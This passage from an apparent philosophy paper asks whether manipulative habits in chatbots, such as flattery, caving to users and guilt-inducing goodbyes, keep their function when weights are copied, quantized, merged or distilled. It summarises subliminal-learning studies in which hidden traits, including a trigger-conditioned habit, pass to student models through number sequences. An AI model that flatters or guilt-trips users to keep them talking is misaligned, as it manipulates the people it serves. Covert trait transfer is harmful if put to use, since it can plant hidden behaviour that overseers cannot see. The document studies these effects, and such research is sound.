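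Reward is a poor candidate for a model's success because a finished model receives none unless its developer resumes training. Approval is closer to what matters for manipulation, but it isn't obvious why a user's approval should count as the model's success. Staying in service is the closest equivalent to survival, and it fits Bigelow and Pargetter's suggestion that an artifact's function depends on its propensity to be selected. Whether a habit such as flattery has a function then depends partly on the company that runs the model. Flattery has a function if the company keeps models that users like, but not if it withdraws models that flatter, even when users enjoy the flattery.

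On etiological theories, the flattery in the made-up example has the function of winning approval if training selected it for that effect or, on the weaker theories, if the effect helped it persist. On the propensity theory, it has that function as long as users still approve of flattery and their approval helps keep the model in service. The informative replies also win approval, so they have the same function on both accounts, and having it does not by itself make a reply manipulative.

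The two theories can give different results for the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. If users' ratings selected its flattery, then on the etiological theory the flattery had the function of winning approval the whole time the model was in service, and would still have it in any stored copy. On a propensity theory that measures success by staying in service, the answer depends on which surroundings count as the model's natural habitat, because flattery helped the model to be chosen in the small trial but led OpenAI to remove it after its release to ChatGPT's users at large.

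## An exact copy of the weights

Suppose the company that runs the reaction-trained chatbot copies its weights onto a second server. The second server answers goodbyes with the same guilt-inducing remarks, although nobody has trained its copy of the weights and no user has yet reacted to it. The copied weights have their values because the original weights had them, and if training had produced other values, the second server would have received those. Swampman, whom lightning assembled by chance, has no such causal connection to the man he resembles. This difference matters if functions require a history, because the copy might otherwise seem to be in Swampman's position.

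Millikan's first condition for having a proper function, which concerns reproductions, covers this copy and any copy of it. Resemblance alone doesn't satisfy the condition. Driftwood can look just like an oar without being one, and scratches that a glacier leaves on a rock don't form the word "green", even if they look like it.

The original hardly has a stronger claim to having functions than the copy. Training ends with an adjustment to the weights, and the resulting model has not yet produced a reply for anyone to rate. The company then saves the weights to a file and sends the file to its servers, which load it into memory, so users only talk to copies. If copying removed functions, the reaction-trained chatbot would have lost its functions before the first customer used it.

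### Backups, leaks and downloads

Millikan's condition requires that the copy exist because earlier items performed the function. Whether a copied model meets this requirement seems to depend on why someone copied the model.

An automatic backup program copies all the files in a folder every night, whatever they contain. It would copy a model that insulted its users as exactly as any other, so the effect of a model's habits on users does not explain why the program copied the model.

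Leaks have more varied causes. An employee might post the weights online because they were the company's newest or because nobody had protected the folder, and then persuasion again plays no part. But if the employee chose this model because it was popular, and it was popular because it kept people talking, then the habit's effect on users helps to explain the leak.

The effect matters most when thousands of people download a model because they like its manner. Even then, it may not be the effect that worries a critic. Someone who downloads the chatbot because it seemed warm in a demonstration may never have tried to say goodbye to it. In that case, the download is evidence that the model's manner attracts new users, but it doesn't show whether guilt keeps them using it.

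Suppose there is one file of a guilt-inducing model and one of a plain model. If a backup program doubles every file each night, there will be 1,024 of each after ten nights, and the guilt-inducing model will still make up half of the total. If users instead download the guilt-inducing model 300 times and the plain one 100 times, the guilt-inducing model's share rises to about 75%. The backup program makes equally many copies of both models, so by the covariance equation for selection, the share with the guilt-inducing habit cannot change. Because the program copies without selecting, additional backups add no evidence of selection.

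The backup may still meet Millikan's proviso, since "it exists because of those performances" can be about either the file or the habit it contains. The file is on the backup disk because the backup program ran. It contains a guilt-inducing habit because the original model had that habit, and the original had it because guilt kept users talking. If users had hated such remarks, the program would still have run that night, but it would have saved a model without the habit.

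Millikan's account of bodily organs supports reading the proviso in terms of the habit. She says an organ's proper function is roughly one that its ancestors performed and that helped the genes responsible for it to proliferate. A dividing cell copies harmful and useful genes alike, much as a backup program copies files whatever they contain, but a lamb's heart still has a function. Selection explains which genes were there for the cell to copy, just as training explains which weights were in the folder. On this reading, the backup and the leaked file both inherit the function through the history of the habit. A popular download also inherits it, and may add some new history of its own.

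A strict etiological theorist could object that hearts had to pump in every generation before the lamb, whereas the habit did nothing between the end of training and the backup. But requiring a trait to act at every step of its history seems too strict, because an animal's instinct to flee from fire would then lose its function in any generation that saw no fire.

The explanation condition gives the same result. The copy induces guilt because the original did, and the original did so partly because guilt tends to keep people from leaving. If the original instead chose its replies by predicting how each user would react, the copy makes the same predictions, and its individual replies also meet the condition.

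### The file, the instance, the habit and the model line

A backup program exists to protect a company against data loss by producing copies, so by Millikan's second condition, the backup file has the derived function of restoring lost data. The habit recorded in the file has the function of keeping users in conversation. These functions don't conflict because they belong to different things. The habit persisted because users approved of it, so it has the persuasive function whatever purpose the file serves.

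A further question is which thing does the manipulating when the habit operates. Grindrod (2024) notes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a language model is strictly different from the chatbots it powers. A file on a disk influences nobody until a program loads and runs it. Engineers call each running program an instance, and a company may run hundreds of instances of one model at once. One can also speak of a model line, the succession of versions that a company releases under one name. A habit may persist in a line even though the weights change between versions.

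Suppose a company serves 50,000 users from 200 instances of a single model, and one evening every user says goodbye and gets a guilt-inducing reply. There is one manipulator if we count the model or the line, 200 if we count instances, and 50,000 if we treat each conversation as a separate chatbot. However we count them, the same facts about training explain all 50,000 replies. Adding an instance may add a manipulator, but it doesn't make any reply more or less manipulative.

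How we count manipulators does affect what it would take to remove one. Switching off a server is enough to remove an instance, but to remove a manipulative line, the company would have to make sure that later versions lacked the habit too. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, it removed one version, and the line continued with an earlier one.

### Copies at lower precision

Many copies that people run are not exact. To save memory, developers often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Quantization programs typically divide the weights into small groups, record a scale for each group, and round every weight to one of the few permitted values. This shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 4. Nearly all of the weights change slightly, and the model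 may or may not keep the same tendencies.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied caving, a kind of flattery in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects to it. They compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, at 4 bits and at full precision. The two versions gave the same initial answer to 39 of 40 multiple-choice questions. Moving an instruction about the answer's format from the user's objection to the original question reduced caving in both versions, by 7.8 percentage points at 4 bits and 11.1 at full precision. With so few questions, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference in caving between the two versions.

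Studies of social bias suggest that the amount of rounding matters a great deal. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), 8-bit versions showed orders of magnitude fewer changes in behaviour than 4-bit versions, and larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that, at 3 bits, three models began giving stereotyped answers on between 6% and 21% of the test items where they had shown no bias. A standard measure of how well a model predicts text barely reflected the damage at 8 bits, and even at 3 bits it worsened by less than 11% for the most resilient model. By contrast, *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) reports no increase in stereotyping at any of three model sizes. Compression made the smallest model's answers less varied, while the larger two mostly changed in style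 and used more dashes.

Even an 8-bit version of a model is not an exact copy. A model's answers can vary a little even when its weights stay the same, for instance after a restart or on different software, so researchers need to know how large this variation is before they attribute a difference to rounding. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), both 8-bit versions of a decision-making model differed from the original by more than restarts could explain.

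The most informative experiment concerns a harmless preference for pandas. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) gave this preference to copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, in two ways. Some copies picked it up indirectly, by training on lists of numbers that a panda-preferring copy of the same model had written. Others trained on text that expressed the preference openly, until it was about as strong as in the first group. Control models trained on lists of numbers from a copy without the preference. The researchers then compressed all the models and measured how likely each was to name the panda as its favourite animal. For 4-bit compression, they used two methods, HQQ and NF4.

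| Version | Control models | Preference learned from numbers | Preference learned from open text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17% | 53–56% | 51% |
| 8 bits (HQQ) | 17% | 57% | 52% |
| 4 bits (HQQ) | 17% | 61–67% | 50–52% |
| 4 bits (NF4) | 18% | 28–30% | 51–53% |

The two 4-bit methods made rounding errors of almost the same total size, yet one strengthened the indirectly learned preference and the other removed most of it. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors among neighbouring weights, without changing the size of any error, the preference ranged from about 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. The openly learned preference was much steadier, which the researchers point out may be because it had required smaller changes to the weights. They tested only one model and one preference, but their results give some reason to expect a persuasive habit to survive at 8 bits. At 4 bits,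 its survival may depend on how the model acquired it and which program did the rounding.

### When a changed copy is still a reproduction

Millikan's condition concerns the properties that helped the earlier items perform the function, so a compressed model can be a reproduction without matching the original number for number. She leaves the exact definition of reproduction to an earlier book, but a natural test is whether the copy has the property because the original had it. If the original had lacked the habit, a copy made in the same way would have lacked it too.

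The panda experiment included nearly this test. Masud and Shefa compressed the control models with the same methods, and their preference for pandas stayed at 17% or 18%, so rounding alone does not produce the preference. The preference fell to 28–30% in the NF4 copies, but the remaining gap of 10 to 12 points over the controls came from the original models and counts as reproduced. The increase under HQQ, from about 55% to about 64%, is harder to classify, because the preference came from the original but the increase came from the particular rounding errors. Similarly, if a 4-bit chatbot induced guilt more often than its original, the habit would have a history of success with users, but the increase would not.

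The experiment also shows why similarity between two sets of weights is a poor test of whether a copy has the same habit. Under NF4, more than 99% of the change that training had made to the weights survived, but the preference fell to about 30% of its former strength. The habit also depends on the whole network, not on a separable piece of the file that a copy either includes or omits. Masud and Shefa had never trained the network's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, yet rounding only that layer to 3 bits lowered the preference from 53–56% to 41–42%. The same rounding hardly changed models without the preference. One therefore has to look for the habit in what the copy does.

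At 2 bits, the compressed models no longer answered in words, but there is no sharp point between them and a faithful 8-bit copy at which the habit stops being the original's. Millikan accepts that her definition has borderline cases, which she attributes to a partial failure of whatever produced the item. Careless compression seems a fair example of such a failure.

### The average of two models

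Developers also make new models by averaging the weights of old ones. The average of two unrelated networks is usually useless, but Wolfe's *Model Merging* describes research suggesting that averaging works because the models share an ancestor. Once a base model has had enough training, networks derived from it can be blended with little loss of performance. An averaged model thus has something like two parents that share an ancestor.

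Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes models, made the final version of its small model SmolLM3 by combining the weights of earlier versions. *SmolLM3* (2025) explains that training on preferred and rejected answers had improved the model in most respects, but the resulting model handled long documents badly. The developers therefore added 0.9 times the weights of the preference-trained model, itself an average of several saved versions, to 0.1 times the weights of an earlier version that handled long documents well.

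Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured flattery in SmolLM3 at each stage of its development, including before and after the developers averaged its two parent models. The model agreed with users' stated opinions 91.8% of the time before averaging and 91.7% after. A broader measure of social flattery, which covers validating users and accepting their premises, went from 74.2% to 74.5%. The stability of this second score is less striking because the other parent already scored about 73%. When users pushed back against correct answers, the averaged model gave way in 42.6% of cases, down from 48.0%.

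The result on one measure was very different. Yang and colleagues gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post. The preference-trained parent still sided with the writer 54.2% of the time, and the other parent did so 9.2% of the time. If behaviour averaged as weights do, the averaged model would have sided with the writer about 50% of the time (0.9 × 54.2 + 0.1 × 9.2). It did so 65.6% of the time, more often than either parent.

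To apply the same test of dependence to an averaged model, one would repeat the averaging with a version of the first parent that lacked the habit and see whether the habit disappeared. If it did, the habit came from that parent and kept its history. If the habit appeared in the average although neither parent had it, nobody's reactions would explain it. The rise from 54.2% to 65.6% is a mild example of this, since siding with the writer has a history in at least one parent but the additional 11 points apparently do not.

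Copying can pass on only the history that a habit already has. Yang and colleagues found that most of the flattery in SmolLM3 and two other models was present before any preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers. Even the preference training did not always depend on people's reactions, since part of SmolLM3's treated a larger model's answers as better than a smaller model's. The averaged SmolLM3 may therefore be a good reproduction of a flattering model without its flattery having the function of winning anyone's approval.

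### Same dispositions, same function

The second server has the same dispositions as the first. On a propensity theory, if it also serves the same kind of customers for the same company, its habit has the same function from the moment it starts. It doesn't matter whether the weights arrived by backup, theft or download. A backup that nobody has run yet can be compared with a bee's sting, which has a function even if the bee never uses it.

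A propensity theorist can also judge inexact copies more simply, in principle, because only their present tendency counts. If the effect on pandas carried over to persuasion, an NF4 copy might induce guilt too rarely to help keep the model in service, so the habit would have lost its function. An HQQ copy might induce guilt more often than the original, and the propensity theorist would have no reason to treat the increase as an accident of rounding.

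An etiological theorist can apply one training record to all of a model's copies, provided there is evidence of where the copies came from and that they kept the habit. In practice, showing that they kept it requires a good deal of testing. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) studied three small models and found that the number of bits per weight did not predict whether a compressed version would refuse harmful requests more or less often. It concluded that each version has to be compared with its original.

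The propensity theory also doesn't explain why two servers on different continents answer goodbyes with the same reproachful sentence. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if they had arrived at it separately, and saying that they have the same disposition only restates the fact. They give the same answer because both run copies of one original model, which had the habit because of how earlier users reacted.

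A propensity theorist can accept all of this as ordinary causal history and deny that a theory of function has to provide it. It is reasonable to separate the two, but anyone who applies the explanation condition to the copy's habit will still need the history of the original.

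## A student distilled from a manipulative teacher

A company can pass on a model's habits without copying its weights, by training another model to imitate its answers. Suppose the company that runs the reaction-trained chatbot wants a cheaper version. It collects the chatbot's answers to many messages and trains a smaller model, the student, to give similar ones. The student then replies to goodbyes with guilt-inducing remarks, as its teacher does. No user has ever reacted to the student, and it may share none of the teacher's weights.

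### How distillation works

Engineers begin with a collection of prompts, which may come from real users, hired writers or a program. The teacher answers each prompt, and the engineers discard any answers they consider unsuitable. They then train the student on the rest. At every point in an answer, the training program compares the student's prediction of the next word with what the teacher predicted or wrote, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.

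There are two usual ways to measure this difference. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the engineers have access to the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to match them by minimising

−Σ p(y) log q(y),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y, p(y) is the teacher's probability for y, and q(y) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

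Engineers who have only the teacher's text minimise −log q(y) for each token y in it. The teacher writes each token with probability p(y), so over many answers this loss averages out to the same sum. Training on text therefore moves the student in the same direction on average, but the student needs more answers because each one contains less information.

Neither formula includes a term for users' reactions. If the teacher gives two replies the same probability, they count equally, even if one delights users and the other drives them away. Users' reactions can affect the student only if they shaped the teacher's probabilities earlier or if they influence which prompts and answers the engineers use.

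### Is the student's habit a reproduction?

On Millikan's theory, the student's habit has the function of keeping users in conversation if it reproduces the teacher's habit and exists because the teacher's habit kept users talking. It can count as a reproduction even though the student does not copy the teacher's weights and may have far fewer of them, because Millikan's definition also covers customs, which people pass on without copying one another's brains. A child who learns from her grandmother to say "safe journey" at the door has reproduced a custom, even if their brains produce the words differently.

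The student may reproduce the habit badly. Millikan remarks that a child who pronounces "sin" like "thin" has mispronounced "sin", not correctly pronounced "thin", because "sin" is the word she was copying. Similarly, a student might make the guilt-inducing remark so clumsily that users take it for an ordinary farewell. On Millikan's view, it would still be a poor copy of the remark rather than a good farewell.

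On Millikan's account, the student's replies can have the function of keeping people talking even if a program wrote the prompts that the teacher answered. In that case, the replies the student copied kept nobody talking, so they performed no function themselves. But Millikan allows for copies of copies, and those replies came from the same habit as the teacher's earlier replies to real users, which did keep people talking.

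Exact copying preserves the way a teacher chooses its replies, but distillation may not. Suppose the teacher chooses each reply by predicting how the user will react. A student trained on the teacher's text might learn only to answer goodbyes with guilt-inducing replies, because that is enough to match the text. Guilt's tendency to keep people talking would explain each of the teacher's replies because the teacher predicts that effect, but it would explain the student's replies only because it shaped the text the student learned from. Telling the student that a certain user hates such remarks would not change its replies.

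### A function from the teacher or from the training procedure

The student might instead have a derived proper function, which a product gets from the device that made it. The teacher is an obvious candidate for that device, since its habit has the function of keeping users in conversation. But Millikan requires that the device normally perform its function by producing things of the same kind as the product. The teacher normally keeps users talking by producing replies, not other models, so the student fails this requirement, though the replies it learned from would meet it.

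The training procedure is a better candidate. Engineers use distillation to make students that answer like their teachers, so the student has the derived function of answering like its teacher. A student that learns everything except its teacher's use of guilt is therefore defective as a product of distillation, even though its users are better off.

Answering like the teacher is a different function from keeping users in conversation. A photocopier's function is to reproduce whatever is on the page, and a photocopied advertisement gets its function of selling soap from the advertiser, not the photocopier. Likewise, distillation would have worked equally well with a plain-spoken teacher, producing a plain-spoken student. If the company ordered the student to keep its customers talking, that purpose might supply the persuasive function, but distillation alone does not. For an etiological theorist,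 reproduction is a more promising way to explain how the student could have that function.

### Does the explanation carry along the chain?

The explanation condition, as Cardiff University words it, requires only that the behaviour's presence be "partly explained by its tendency" to influence people. It doesn't mention reproduction or devices. The student answers goodbyes with guilt because the teacher did, and the teacher did so because guilt keeps people from leaving. If the first link in such a chain always helps explain the last, the student meets the condition.

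If one thing explains a second, and the second explains a third, the first does not always explain the third. A stock example in the philosophy of causation concerns a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. The boulder explains why he ducked, and ducking explains why he survived, but he hardly survived because of the boulder, since it also created the danger and he would have survived without it. The student's habit of making guilt-inducing remarks, however, does depend on the start of its chain, which is the effect guilt had on users. If guilt had driven them away, training would have made such remarks rare in the teacher, and the student would have learned to make them rarely too.

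The chain of causes that explains one behaviour can also begin with a different behaviour. Suppose the teacher's guilt-inducing remarks keep so many people at their screens that newspapers complain, and the company adds a notice telling users that they may leave whenever they like. The notice is explained by the remarks' tendency to keep people from leaving, rather than by any such tendency of its own. The condition concerns a behaviour's own tendency, so the notice does not meet it. The student's guilt-inducing remarks do meet it, because the chain that explains them starts with the effect of the same kind of remark.

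Dependence is good evidence that a chain holds, but the explanation can be correct without it. Suppose the company wanted guilt-inducing goodbyes so much that it would have written some by hand if the teacher had lacked the habit. The student would then have made such remarks either way, but it actually learned them from the teacher. The company's unused plan does not change why the teacher made them.

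These examples suggest that the explanation carries over to the student if the student has the habit because the teacher had it, and the teacher had it because of its effect on people. Counting only the reactions of a model's own users would add a new restriction, since "partly explained" sets no limit on the number of steps. It would also let a company escape the charge of running a manipulative chatbot by training a fresh model on the old one's answers.

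### A student that copies its teacher's rate

In the earlier approval example, the model ended up flattering in about 53% of its replies if users liked flattery and in 2.5% if they didn't. Suppose engineers distil one student from each version. The students start out identical, each flattering in 10% of its replies, and the engineers use the same prompts and program for both.

The distillation formula has its lowest value when a student's rate equals its teacher's, so with enough training one student flatters in about 53% of its replies and the other in 2.5%. If the students learned from text alone, the match would be slightly looser, because a sample of 1,000 answers from the more flattering teacher would contain about 530 flattering ones, give or take 16. The students' rates differ by about 50 percentage points, even though no user ever rated either student, because the users who rated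 their teachers liked different things.

The difference supports the claim that users' approval explains the student's habit, but it does not prove that anything selected flattery for its effect on people during the student's training. If exclamation marks again appear in all the flattering replies and no others, the students will use them at the same two rates as flattery, even if no user cares about punctuation. The use of exclamation marks will then depend on users' reactions just as strongly as the flattery does. Because the student's training treats both features alike, one would have to examine the teacher's training to find out which feature users had rewarded.

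In the student's training, a reply becomes more common if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, whether or not people like it. Suppose tastes change after the teacher's training, so that users now approve only half of flattering replies. The student of the flattering teacher will still rise to 53%, because its training does not depend on users' approval. Its flattery has the function of winning approval on an etiological theory that allows a student to inherit functions from its teacher. It probably has no such function on a propensity theory, because informative replies now do better with users, and a company that keeps whatever its users like would prefer a student that gives more of them.

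Companies can also use a distilled student as the teacher of another. If each student kept 90% of the difference between the two histories, the tenth student in one line would still flatter over 17 percentage points more often than the tenth in the other. After 50 generations the gap would be about a quarter of a point, and the original users' approval would explain almost nothing about how often the latest model flatters. There is no obvious point between the tenth and fiftieth generations at which the flattery stops being "partly explained" by that approval.

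If the engineers keep only replies that users approved, the student can learn to flatter more often than its teacher. Suppose the flattering teacher talks to real users, who still approve 80% of its flattering replies and 60% of its informative ones. Flattery makes up 53% of the teacher's replies but about 60% of the approved ones, so the student learns to flatter in about 60% of its replies.

This step is a new round of selection, in which users' approval determines whether flattering or informative replies enter the training data for the student to imitate. The additional seven points come from users liking flattery in these conversations, even if the teacher's original 53% had another source. Even if the teacher had picked up the habit by accident, this filter would give it a history of success with users. Users are still reacting only to the teacher's replies, much as a farmer selects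 next year's crop by tasting this year's.

### A habit learned from numbers

So far, the student's training data have contained the habit it learned. But in 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the original design and repeat part of it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

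The researchers first give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency to give harmful answers. They can do this by fine-tuning it or by putting an instruction in its system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each conversation. The teacher then writes something unrelated, such as number sequences, computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A student trains on what remains. It starts as the same model as the teacher but has not been given the trait. A control student trains on similar data from a model without the trait. Finally, the researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

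In the replication, each teacher was instructed to love one of ten animals and wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences. The filter kept only continuations that contained nothing but correctly separated numbers and were no longer than requested. Each student trained on 10,000 of these. The results broadly confirmed the original finding, which Masud and Shefa also relied on to produce their panda-preferring models.

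Van der Weijden and colleagues found even larger effects when the teachers favored a politician. When teacher and student both started from Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78%. A simple statistical program could barely distinguish a teacher's number sequences from the control sequences, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

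Whether a student picks up its teacher's trait can depend on whether the two share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original researchers' finding that a love of owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. It reports the same pattern for the ability to count letters. Training on a good Qwen counter's answers to unrelated instructions raised another Qwen model's accuracy from 27% to as much as 60%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. It was able to learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 81%.

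The failures suggest that the signal depends on how a particular network happens to connect numbers with owls. If the numbers contained a hidden message about owls, any sufficiently capable model should be able to learn it. There may be exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects.

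Dubiński and colleagues tested a habit in which a certain kind of message triggers a certain kind of reply. Making users feel guilty can take a similar form, though none of these experiments taught a model to do that. The teachers answered 95.5% of prompts containing a woman's name in French. The students trained only on number sequences, yet on average they answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French, and none of the prompts with men's names or no names. So a student can pick up a conditional habit from data that contain neither the trigger nor the response, although the students here showed it much less reliably than their teachers.

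### Why unrelated outputs can carry a habit

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a short version of the original mathematical argument. The argument concerns one small training step by a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher.

Let J be the matrix that gives how much each output changes per unit change in each weight, measured at the shared starting weights. The outputs are those the student has to match, such as its predictions about the next number in a sequence. If training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount t, the teacher's outputs change by about Jt. The student's weights have not changed yet, so the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jt.

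The student now takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference. With step size η, its weights move by

s = η Jᵀ(Jt) = η JᵀJt,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The inner product of the two moves, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, is

t · s = η tᵀJᵀJt = η |Jt|² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's overall change, whatever outputs it matches. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's training did not change those outputs. If the student matches probabilities by the distillation formula instead, another matrix appears between Jᵀ and J, but the inner product still cannot be negative.

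Suppose the teacher's training was also a single gradient step on some task. Then t points in the direction that improves performance on that task fastest. Since s does not point against t, the student's performance cannot get worse, to a first approximation, and will normally improve.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. The model's tendency to induce guilt is a, and the number it writes is a + b. The teacher and student both start with both weights at zero. Training raises the teacher's a to 0.1, so the number it writes also becomes 0.1. The student then takes a step of size 0.5 towards matching that number, which raises both of its weights to 0.05. It now writes the same number as the teacher and has half the teacher's tendency to induce guilt, although it was trained only to match the number.

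A student with a different base model might compute its number as b − a. Training it to write 0.1 would raise b to 0.05 and lower a to −0.05. The student would then match the teacher's number exactly but be less likely to induce guilt than before training.

Even with shared weights, the result guarantees only overall agreement, so a particular habit can shift the opposite way. Suppose the teacher's training raised a to 0.1 but also lowered b to −0.3. The teacher's number is then −0.2, and to match it the student lowers both weights to −0.1. The inner product of the two moves is still positive, at 0.02, but the teacher has become more inclined to induce guilt and the student less. Van der Weijden and colleagues found some reversals. When the teacher loved elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students trained on its numbers named that animal less often than the control did.

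Real training takes many steps, and the sensitivities in J change with the weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many steps, where a tendency towards alignment remains but the strict guarantee does not. The paper also describes a version of the experiment with a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has spare outputs that play no part in its training on digits. A student trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise recognises real digits much better than chance.

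Zhang and Chen ran similar experiments and found that the student did best when the teacher had moved a moderate distance. If the teacher had barely moved, it had little to pass on, and if it had moved very far, the approximation failed. They also tested a teacher that recognised digits correctly but had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. The student matched only its ordinary outputs for digits. Convolutional networks, a common type for images, passed on almost none of the confusion, while a simpler network passed on about 41% of it. Shared starting weights are therefore not enough for the student to pick up the teacher's change, which also has to show in the outputs that the student matches.

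### How robust is the effect?

The results in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) give the most reason for scepticism. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size is set by the rank. Nief and colleagues found that animal preferences passed to students most strongly at intermediate ranks, less at lower or higher ones, and not at all when they fine-tuned all the weights.

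The preferences also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student trained on numbers from a teacher that had a preference for wolves, under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 1% under a prompt that called it Qwen. When the researchers switched off the LoRA addition only where the model processed the name in its prompt, most of the effect disappeared. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on behaviour.

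Dubiński and colleagues transferred more complex traits, but all of their students also used LoRA, so their results do not resolve this objection. Zhang and Chen's small networks learned without LoRA, so the effect is not limited to it, but the effect may matter little for language models that engineers train in full.

The training objective made a large difference in some cases. For their hardest task, Dubiński and colleagues used a small network with random weights that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher, a language model, learned to predict the network's results and then wrote word lists, with all digits removed. When a student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for those lists, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's results, compared with 92% for the teacher's. When a student was trained on the text alone, its predictions explained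 none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four numbers. Training on text alone did transfer the habit of speaking French, but more weakly than matching probabilities did, and it took 50 times as many number sequences.

Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Mistral's Ministral-8B, and a smaller one in Google's Gemma than in Qwen. Replacing number sequences with chess moves generally weakened the effect, while shorter numbers strengthened it. Among the Qwen students that had picked up an animal preference, only about half of replies named a single animal as requested, compared with 99% for the controls, so training had disrupted the models' answers as well as changing their preferences.

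These experiments show that unrelated data can pass on a habit, but not that this often happens in ordinary distillation. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much their findings matter in practice. A company that distilled a chatbot would probably include some goodbyes in its training data, so the student could learn the guilt-inducing replies directly.

### Reproduced or merely carried along?

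Suppose a student acquires the guilt-inducing habit by training only on its teacher's numbers. The training program adjusted the student's weights only to match those numbers, but the student acquired the habit too because some of the same weights affect both. In the student's training, the habit is therefore like the colour of the small balls in Sober's toy, which passed through the holes because of their size. Someone might conclude that the student does not reproduce the habit and has it only by accident.

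But copying often passes on traits that it does not act on directly. For example, a dividing cell passes on the genes for a heart. A trait can be both a by-product of copying and a reproduction of the parent's trait, as long as the offspring has it because the parent did. The control students did not acquire the trait, which is good evidence that the manipulative teacher's student has it because its teacher did.

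A stricter test is whether different habits in the teacher produce matching habits in the student. Students of teachers that love pandas or eagles generally come to prefer the same animal as their teacher, but students of teachers that love elephants, dogs or tigers fail the test. If a student of a guilt-inducing teacher became less inclined to induce guilt, its new behaviour would depend on the teacher's habit without reproducing it.

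How literally the student reproduces the teacher's trait depends on the mechanism, which researchers still dispute. Nief and colleagues attribute to Zur and colleagues the hypothesis that a model cannot make certain numbers more likely without also making certain words more likely. The connection between a particular number and "owl" would then be a quirk of the network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student acquires a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal state that pushes its answers towards the trait. If the same direction produces the teacher's trait, the student has reproduced part of the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

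Dubiński and colleagues found that a single such vector could not account for everything their students had learned. On familiar kinds of input, the best vector they could construct predicted the random network about as well as the student did. On values between the whole numbers used in training, the vector explained only 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%. At least in this case, the student had learned a more general version of the teacher's ability than the vector could reproduce.

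The student may also acquire a trait other than the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how training on the data of a teacher with one trait affected 30 different traits, and found clusters of related traits that tend to transfer together. A guilt-inducing teacher's numbers might, for example, make a student flatter people. The student would flatter because the teacher induced guilt, and the teacher induced guilt because guilt keeps people talking. But the effect of flattery on people plays no part in this history, so the student's flattery does not meet the explanation condition by this route, just as the company's notice did not. If the numbers passed on the guilt-inducing habit itself, that habit would meet the condition.

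A student can also acquire a trait when its own training involves selection. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote its own lists and received a reward based on the probability that a second model, the judge, assigned to them. The judge had a hidden trait, and the student acquired it without reading anything the judge had written. Training selected lists for being probable to the judge, and the trait spread as a by-product. If the trait has a function of influencing people, that function must have come from the judge's history.

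On a propensity theory, it does not matter whether a student learned to induce guilt from numbers, transcripts or a judge's scores, as long as the habit helps keep the student in service. However, the fragility that Nief and colleagues found could make the habit's function depend on a line in the system prompt. If the company renamed its chatbot there, the habit might almost vanish, along with any present tendency to keep users talking. Changing the name back might restore both without any further training.

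## A model that learned persuasion from human writing

The imitator, the chatbot trained only to imitate human writing, learned its guilt-inducing goodbyes from letters, novels, chat logs and other text in which people make one another feel bad about leaving, rather than from a manipulative teacher model. It also learned phrasing common in advertisements, sales scripts and campaign speeches. People kept using much of that phrasing partly because it persuaded readers, so it may have kept its persuasive function in the model. But the training rewarded the model only for predicting text.

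Training a model on human writing follows the same formula as training a student model on a teacher's text, with human writers as the teacher. An advertisement that sold a million bars of soap counts no more in this training than one of equal length that sold none.

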